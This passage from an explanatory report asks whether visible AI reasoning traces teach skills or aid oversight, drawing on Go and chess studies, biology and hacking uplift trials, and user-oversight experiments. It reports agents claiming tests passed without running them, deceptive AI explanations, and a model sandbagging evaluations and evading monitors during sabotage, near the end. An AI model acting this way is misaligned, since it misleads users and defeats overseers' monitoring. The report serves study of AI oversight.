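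All these studies also compare using AI with some other way of spending the time, such as practising alone. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer could still change how much users learn, even if they learn less either way than people who never used an AI. The closest test of this is Shen and Tamkin's comparison of people who delegated with people who asked questions afterwards, but it is based on six people.

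### What Go professionals learned

Go offers something closer to a natural experiment on visible reasoning. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a world champion with moves that no professional would have considered. Players could study its games, but they had to guess the reasons for its moves. That changed in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone could run. For any position, it displayed candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and the sequence of play it predicted.

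Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to ask what professionals had learned. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position, they had Leela Zero pick its own move and then estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had actually chosen. They subtracted one from the other:

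gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

If Leela Zero's move would leave a player with a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's own move leaves 51 percent, the gap is 4 points. The average gap was 3.52 points. A smaller gap means better play, at least by Leela Zero's estimates.

The gap barely changed while only AlphaGo's games were public, but it narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out. Shin and colleagues also compared players who could use the new programs with players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little access to them. The gap narrowed for the players with access and stayed roughly flat for those in the military. Shin and colleagues concluded that professionals had learned from seeing the programs' reasoning rather than from their moves alone.

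If that is right, it is the best real-world evidence that visible reasoning can teach a difficult skill. In an essay on these results, Karlsson doubts, with good reason, that players improved by imitating the program's displayed thinking. Karlsson connects this explanation with a theory called cognitive apprenticeship. According to the theory, people learn best by imitating someone they can watch, which works badly for mental skills. Displaying the program's thinking would let players imitate that too.

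Leela Zero let players practise as well as view its reasoning. AlphaGo's games were a fixed collection, but with Leela Zero players could set up any position, try their own ideas and see at once how much each one hurt their chances of winning. They could also play against the program. This practice with immediate feedback might have improved their game even if the program had shown only a score for each move. A user reading a finished trace gets no such practice unless they go back to the model with questions.

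The improvement also appeared mostly in each player's first 50 moves, with no visible change from there to move 140. Openings are similar across matches, so a professional can memorise a good reply and use it again. Later positions are more complicated and rarely repeat, which Shin and colleagues suggest may be why players couldn't improve there despite trying. If so, the professionals showed a lot of near transfer, but the evidence that their judgement improved more generally is weak.

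The measure adds to the uncertainty, because players learned from Leela Zero and the study also used it to score their play. A player who copied the openings it rated highest would score well even if other openings were equally strong. The comparison with players in the military also has a weakness, because those players lost more than access to AI. They could enter at most one tournament a month and were cut off from recent developments in the game.

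Two other studies also found that play improved, but they don't separate moves from reasoning in the same way. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had played before. Treacy (2025), in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, in which players made better decisions when they followed strategies an AI program had suggested.

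These moves come from real matches, where players are supposed to choose their own moves. Some could have cheated, but Karlsson thinks cheating is too rare to explain the trend. The improvement lasted more than two years after Leela Zero's release. However, the professionals could refresh their knowledge with the program between matches, so this isn't a clean test of retention.

### What chess grandmasters learned from positions

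Nobody controlled what the players looked at in the Go studies. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) chose the material and tested four chess grandmasters before and after they saw it. All four had held world championship titles. The material came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and the researchers aimed to teach ideas that human players didn't already have.

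Finding such ideas took a lot of work. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence it preferred with worse ones it had explored. They looked for a pattern in the program's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred sequence, or weaker if the plan was to avoid something, and called this pattern a concept. They used other positions that fitted the pattern as examples of the concept.

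The researchers then checked whether each concept was worth teaching. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in these positions, trained it on some examples of a concept, and tested it on others. They dropped any concept the weaker version already knew, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest and left fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts.

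Each grandmaster saw three or four of these concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept without help, then reviewed the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and AlphaZero's lines contained only moves, with no explanation.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
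|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the study's 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows why the continuation mattered. The grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing a white bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and was ready to bring it back to the central square when a black pawn chased it away. The pawn's advance justifies the apparently wasted turn because it leaves a weakness near the black king. Several moves later, that weakness lets White give up its queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster could see this only by following the line to its end, and afterwards called the bishop move "clever". This player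 had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

Other attempts failed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept about using space on the board even when a player has fewer pieces. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle of this kind before any teaching, but rejected the right move in another afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but didn't trust the new idea enough to use it, and chose a more familiar move.

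Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its design supports no stronger claim. It tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Some of the improvement might come from easier puzzles in the final set, although the researchers assigned puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, which would help on any AlphaZero puzzle even if they hadn't understood a particular concept. Answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's choice, so a player who had learned the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose would also score better. The study had no later round of puzzles to test whether the grandmasters retained what they had learned.

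### What it took to learn

The grandmasters and the Go professionals learned from material that would mean very little to most people. A list of moves or a column of winning chances doesn't explain the moves, so the players used decades of experience to work out the reasons. A beginner who followed the same bishop manoeuvre would see the bishop move out and back without knowing why. A tool log would probably also mean little to a beginner.

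Learning also took these experts considerable effort. The grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 difficult positions, counting the ones they saw twice. The Go professionals' careers depended on studying, and they had a program they could query as often as they liked. In the year and a half before they had that program, they improved little from AlphaGo's published games. If reading a record were enough for motivated experts, they should have made more progress in that time.

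The readers of cover letters needed no special expertise and only a few minutes to learn, but the task was familiar, the example was short, and they had already had a lesson on what was good about it. The programmers, who fall in between, were competent but new to Trio, and those who asked about ideas or explanations learned a fair amount in less than half an hour.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, which put them in a position much like that of someone with a work deadline. Even so, 12 of the 24 people in the table used the assistant in ways associated with good quiz scores. However, they knew there would be a quiz, and most people who use a model are not tested afterward.

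## What is known about dangerous skills?

Researchers can't safely teach volunteers to make weapons and then test what they remember, as they can with writing cover letters or solving chess puzzles. For dangerous skills, they run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a safe stand-in task with an AI model than without one. Models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with written biology questions, but much less, if at all, with laboratory work and hacking challenges.

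### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people similar to those they worry about, often novices, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use AI models. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and experience, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models. Both groups get the internet because anyone can already search it, so the study measures only what the models add, as the fifth condition requires.

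Everyone attempts the same task, which should be harmless but require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one. For example, researchers worried about dangerous viruses might ask people to produce a harmless virus. They learn more from a task that more closely resembles the dangerous one, but such a task is riskier to run and to publish.

The same uplift can sound large or small depending on how researchers report it. If 3 in 100 people succeed with the internet and 6 in 100 succeed with a model, the model has doubled the success rate, but 94 in 100 still fail.

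Participants in uplift studies usually have access to the model until the end of the study, so the results measure performance with the model rather than learning. A large uplift is therefore possible even if nobody learns anything. A small uplift is more informative about reasoning traces, because people who can't do a task with a model's help probably haven't learned to do it from the model's reasoning.

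### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 of them used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 used only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

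The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

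| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for keeping cells alive came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, with 80 percent succeeding with models and 63 percent without. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and across the last four tasks a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to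 2.62. Models in mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect is unlikely.

The trial can't be much more precise than that, because so few people succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of those without would complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

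Participants' experiences suggest why the models didn't help more. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped.

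Hong and colleagues don't mention reasoning traces when they describe what participants could use. They also didn't test anyone after taking the models away, since data collection ended on the last day of laboratory work. Some people must have learned something, because success with the cells meant keeping them alive through three rounds in a row. But more than half of the people without models also managed that.

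*AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news report from Transformer, describes more worrying results from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. It also reported that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. These results may differ from Hong and colleagues' partly because writing a plan is different from carrying one out.

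### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people who worked only at a computer, and found that models made a much larger difference. All 57 participants were biology novices. Ten, mostly from subjects such as English and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without models. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

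Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices scored 0.277 out of 1 with models and 0.051 without them. Experts, who could use the internet but not AI, scored 0.222 in less time.

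Much of this reflected the models' knowledge rather than the participants'. Models working alone often did better than people using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. People who deferred more to the models also tended to do better, so copying an answer often helped on the test, even though it is a poor way to learn.

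The participants' notes give a little evidence about learning, because Zhang and colleagues asked them when they felt they were learning and when they were just finding answers. One participant who used models felt they were "more finding answers than learning the underlying principles". Another learned a little biology when a problem forced them to work through the details. A participant without models watched a whole video course to understand how a standard search program worked. That person may have learned the most of the three, although nobody in either group scored any points on that task.

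The one exception to the models' advantage was a long design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People without models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the advantage because participants no longer had to find the method. This matters for the fifth condition because a model may add little when a good written account of a technique is already available, and its trace would presumably add even less. However, the result comes from a single task with about 15 participants.

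Zhang and colleagues gave participants a chat tool connected to several models, but their description of it doesn't mention reasoning traces. They didn't test participants later to see what they had retained. The ten people who alternated between working with and without models often worked alone after earlier tasks with models, and the low scores without models suggest that little carried over. This is weak evidence, because the questions covered many topics and no group worked entirely without models.

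### Company trials

AI companies have run similar studies on their own models, usually with far fewer people. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further on tasks related to weapons production than people with only the internet, but every attempt contained critical failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists only one such trial, which Anthropic ran with 8 to 10 people in each group.

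People using more recent models have done better but still made serious mistakes. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 mistakes, while the ten using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete plan.

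Plans made with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than those made with Opus 4.6. But the people using Opus 4.5 had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and small groups vary a good deal by chance, so modest differences between models mean little. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a participant, and its plans averaged 4.0 mistakes. As with the written biology questions, the model did about as well without a person as with one.

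These biologists already knew much of what a novice would have to learn, so the trial measures how far a model extends existing expertise. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether participants saw the model's reasoning and doesn't describe a later test without the model.

By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but in its report on the model it called this a much less clear judgement than before. It believed that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. SecureBio's tests, in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, show that models have improved at biology since the trials with novices, so those trials may understate what people could do today.

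### Novices attacking practice computers

The best controlled evidence on hacking comes from a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 157 participants of varying skill, half of whom had AI models. The tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which people break into practice systems. There were three complete attacks, each made up of a series of questions.

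In a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but its effects on completing an attack were generally not statistically significant across the groups. Half of the people given AI had at least one request refused, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

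In the trial, novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Some of the benefit might last without the AI if it came mainly from skills, but might not if it came mainly from motivation. RAND's summary of the trial mentions neither reasoning traces nor a later test without AI, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

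*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to cybersecurity challenges who attempted them with an AI system. It concludes that AI may shorten part of a beginner's apprenticeship. However, the participant was already a skilled IT professional, and a study of one person can't show how they would have done without AI.

Newer systems have since made these skills less necessary. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. Using models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Human participants had been given eight hours and had almost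 never solved the harder challenges, even with AI from 2025.

An AI agent running on someone's own computer can leave them with a log of the tool calls in a complete attack, which is close to a worked example. But someone who can have an agent carry out an attack in an hour has little reason to spend weeks learning how the attack works.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Many people doubt that any written record could teach someone to make a weapon, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A bread recipe might include the instruction to knead the dough until it is smooth, but a baker knows by touch when to stop. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy and working without contaminating them.

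One of the main sources for this argument is a 2014 study by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of biological weapons programmes run by governments and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that besides money, equipment and documents, programmes needed people who had done similar work before and conditions in which those people could teach one another. Zhang and colleagues cite this study when they call expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

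Applied to reasoning traces, the argument implies that the first condition isn't met for laboratory skills. A trace is text, so it can't contain knowledge that people can't write down. Tool logs don't show what a person must do with their hands either, because they record only what a model did with its tools. A reader might learn which step comes next without being able to carry it out.

The laboratory trial partly supports this argument but also weakens it. People in both groups found videos more helpful than any model, as one would expect if they needed to see the work done. But more than 80 percent of each group failed to assemble DNA, a task for which participants struggled to get correct sequences and materials from the models. Keeping cells alive was by far the easiest core task, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.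 Of the people who had only the internet, 55 percent managed it. So for at least one skill, novices acquired enough tacit knowledge from videos and repeated attempts. However, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with safe materials and no need for secrecy, conditions a weapons programme wouldn't have.

### Can a model coach someone instead?

The usual reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that a model no longer has to write everything down in advance. A beginner can send it a photograph, describe what went wrong and ask what to try next. A human mentor helps in much the same way, and models now know more than many mentors about a wide range of procedures.

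In the laboratory trial, about 60 percent of the people with models used this kind of help by uploading images. Those who uploaded more images, or used the models more overall, were no more likely to succeed at keeping cells alive. People may have asked for more help when they were struggling, so this doesn't prove the help was useless. But it suggests that access to a coach is not enough for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise bad advice. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic may have had a similar problem. Several thought it helped most in areas where they knew least, but one warned that they might have missed its mistakes there.

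Coaching may well improve as models get better at interpreting images and video, which would weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. But coaching happens in the conversation, through questions, answers and practice, so it would continue even if a company hid every reasoning trace. The possibility of better coaching is therefore a good reason to worry about capable models in general, but it does little to show that visible traces make much difference.

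### Why computer skills are different

The argument from tacit knowledge is much weaker for skills that people use entirely on a computer. If a model finds a fault in a program by running six commands, the tool log can record them exactly, and a reader can run them and get the same results. In a laboratory, two people can follow the same instructions and get different results because one has steadier hands.

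Finding software flaws is also easier to practice than growing cells. A learner can repeat an attempt in seconds on legal practice systems, while someone growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake and then have to start again with new materials.

Computer skills still have a tacit part. An experienced programmer may sense that a section of code is suspicious without being able to say why, and a list of commands doesn't teach that judgement. But readers can reproduce, vary and learn from what a log records. The second, third and fourth conditions are therefore more likely to hold for software than for laboratory work.

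Uplift studies have found different results for different computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues found large gains in biology, but most of the RAND participants gained little at hacking. This may be because many of the biology questions needed a single answer that the model could supply, while a successful attack required a person to carry out a series of steps correctly. Once agents could carry out the steps themselves, the people in the RAND challenges made little difference to the results.

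This weakens the worry about traces. People must still do laboratory work themselves, so they have a reason to learn it, but a trace leaves out much of what they need. For computer work, a trace or log can contain nearly everything, but a capable agent can do the work for people, which gives them less reason to learn it. The worry is most plausible for computer skills that someone wants to use after losing access to such an agent, or without leaving a record of asking one.

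### The missing experiment

Researchers still need to test directly whether people learn from traces. They could use a harmless stand-in skill, such as finding ordinary faults in small business programs written in an invented programming language. The Sunday missing from the shop report is one such fault. Participants could not already know the language or look it up, but the reasoning would resemble that used to find security flaws.

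The researchers would have a model solve perhaps ten problems in advance and check that its traces contained the useful techniques. They would then divide participants at random into four groups. Each group would see the same problems and the same answers, but with different records of the model's work:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer only |
| 2 | The answer and a trace summary |
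| 3 | The answer and the raw trace |
| 4 | The answer and the tool log |

Three or four weeks later, all participants would try to find faults in new programs without a model. Some programs would closely resemble the earlier problems, to test near transfer, and others would need the same technique in an unfamiliar setting, to test far transfer. Graders shouldn't know which group each participant was in. Participants should also be supervised or have their screens recorded during the test, because many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot secretly used AI.

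Telling participants about the test would affect the result, because they would probably study the traces more closely than most users do. To measure how much both motivated and casual readers learn, researchers could tell half of each group to expect a test and tell the other half only to check whether the answers look right. They could also record how long each person kept the trace open, to help identify people who didn't read it.

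The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A reasonable target is 0.4 standard deviations, which is close to the benefit that people got from reading a good cover letter. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

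people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Four groups would need 4 × 98 = 392 people.

That number doesn't include a correction for multiple comparisons, each of which adds a chance of a false alarm. If the researchers compare each kind of record with the answer alone, they make three comparisons, and a simple correction divides the 5 percent threshold by three. Each of the four groups then needs about 131 people, or 524 in total. If a fifth of participants don't return for the delayed test, the researchers would need to recruit about 655. Comparing motivated with casual readers would require still more people, and detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many.

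The laboratory trial shows why a pilot would be worthwhile. Almost everyone in it failed at assembling DNA, and if almost everyone fails the final test here too, we will learn little even from a large experiment. The problems need to be too hard to solve by common sense, but easy enough that someone who has learned the technique usually succeeds.

These four groups would test the first four conditions. To test the fifth, the researchers would need a fifth group to spend the same time on an ordinary written lesson about finding faults. If that group did as well as or better than the people who read traces, then people could have learned the skill just as easily without the traces. Even a clear result would apply mainly to skills used on a computer, because reading about faults in a program doesn't involve the practical know-how that laboratory work requires.

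## What do users and overseers gain from visible traces?

Researchers have tested the benefits of visible traces more directly than the harm, with mixed results. Traces helped some people recognise right answers but did not reliably help them spot wrong ones, and a convincing trace could make readers too confident. The evidence that visibility helps is stronger for agents' tool logs, and for outside researchers studying a model, than for users checking a single answer.

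### Checking an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and DeepSeek-R1's answers to them. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Most couldn't solve the questions themselves, so they had to rely on what the model had written. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of supporting text.

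| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw raw traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. Of the answers the trace group accepted, 41.9 percent were wrong, compared with 47.3 percent for the answer-only group. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but these figures don't show that. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so chance could explain some of the differences.

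More worryingly, when participants said a raw trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, but only 55.8 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 percent of the time, and 66.7 percent of their judgements were correct. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, but a clear one is weak evidence that the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases of misleading traces on ordinary questions and similarly concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

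Readers also miss some errors more than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning. They had planted errors in most of the reasoning. Sixty-nine percent of participants noticed an error when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66 percent when it contained an invented detail, but only 39 percent did when it skipped an important step. Omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered reasoning. Confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly two fifths. Everyone saw reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better without it.

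People did much better with the short, plain solutions that Lim and colleagues tested, but they were poor judges of what helped them. They most often chose the format that splits a problem into smaller ones as best for critical evaluation, but it led them to report errors in 20.8 percent of correct solutions, the highest rate of the six formats.

### Finding where an agent went wrong

An agent may take dozens of steps before it reports back, so its final message gives a user little to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their tool logs from 5,851 real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

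Some of the claims were unsupported. One report included the sentence "All tests pass", but the log showed that the agent had searched the test files without running any tests. Reports also tended to match the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan. A user who sees only the report cannot discover either problem.

Developers rely on such claims. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who struggled to review an agent's code sometimes treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is risky if the tests never ran, which a developer could find out from the tool log.

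People may still miss an error that is in the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong total. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, although the interface listed the agent's steps.

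In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong results when shown a flowchart of the process and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap.

In the third study, the researchers linked such a list to the full trace. People who correctly rejected a wrong result took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73 percent to 77 percent. But when people accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

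In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice their own lapses in overseeing agents. Better displays and prompts to check particular steps might help, but both require an accurate record. For software work, that record is mainly the tool log, which may also be the part of a model's output that best conveys a technique. A company that hid tool logs to protect techniques would also hide any evidence that an agent hadn't run its tests.

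### Correcting it in time

A user who watches an agent can stop it before it does damage. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that work against the customer. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they couldn't see its reasons, so they focused on working out what it was doing and paid less attention to the website's tricks.

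Showing the reasons might have freed some of that attention. It might also have divided participants' attention further, because they were already following both the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

Users who notice a problem may still be unable to fix it. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. When they asked for residents' prices, the agent struggled with the request.

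No one has yet tested O'Shei's worry that an agent will go astray for longer if its reasoning is hidden. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave every participant a trace, so their studies can't show how much sooner people intervene when they have one.

### Judging how far to trust a model

Explanations can mislead people more effectively than bare answers. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged true and false news headlines, then saw an AI system's verdict on each one, with or without an explanation. When the system was deceptive, explanations moved people further towards the false belief than a verdict alone, and deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations with no logical connection to the headline had less effect, so readers had some defence. Confidence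 in their own knowledge did not reliably protect people, and some confident people were more easily misled.

These were finished explanations, whereas a raw trace includes expressions of doubt and false starts. Some people who read traces for Felder and colleagues became more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly check itself. A summary that removes this hesitation may remove a useful signal. Results from Palod and colleagues hint at this. Among people who thought they could solve a question given more time, 61.7 percent of judgements were correct with a raw trace and 51.8 percent with a summary. These subgroups are small, and people who said they couldn't solve the question did about equally well with either.

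The effect also depends on the task. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual pattern puzzles did better when they saw the AI's answer, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence. On law school admission questions, people were best at accepting the AI's right answers and overruling its wrong ones when they saw explanations. This may be because they could check the explanations against the text of the question.

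Companies can provide some of this benefit without showing a trace. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a separate model wrote arguments for and against an answer after R1 had finished. People who read these arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group and matched the overall accuracy of the group that read raw traces.

### Learning legitimate skills

The evidence that traces teach legitimate skills is indirect, and it is the same evidence that suggests they teach sensitive ones. An experiment showing that people learn to find faults in business software by reading traces would support both claims. But people can ask the model to teach them harmless skills, so most learners would lose little without the trace.

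Checking and learning probably both depend on close reading. Someone who reads a log closely enough to see that the agent never ran the tests may also learn how it searches for faults. Accepting the result without reading the log provides neither benefit, and *Looks Fine to Me* warns that doing so repeatedly leaves people with fewer opportunities to learn and less prepared to catch subtle errors.

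### What the company can monitor

Companies can also use traces to monitor their models, and they can do this without showing the traces to users. In 2025 OpenAI tested automatic monitors on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95 percent of one kind of cheating, compared with about 60 percent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

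Newer models have weakened this method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

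Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies on traces, a model that reveals less in its traces could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

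OpenAI still monitors full traces within the company and has extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools. It also concludes that it needs ways to audit a model without relying on its trace. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The 95 percent figure from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a monitor would catch today.

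Businesses that run agents on their own systems do lose information when traces are hidden. Their monitors can use only the agent's answers and tool logs, much like OpenAI's weaker monitor in 2025.

### How public display could damage monitoring

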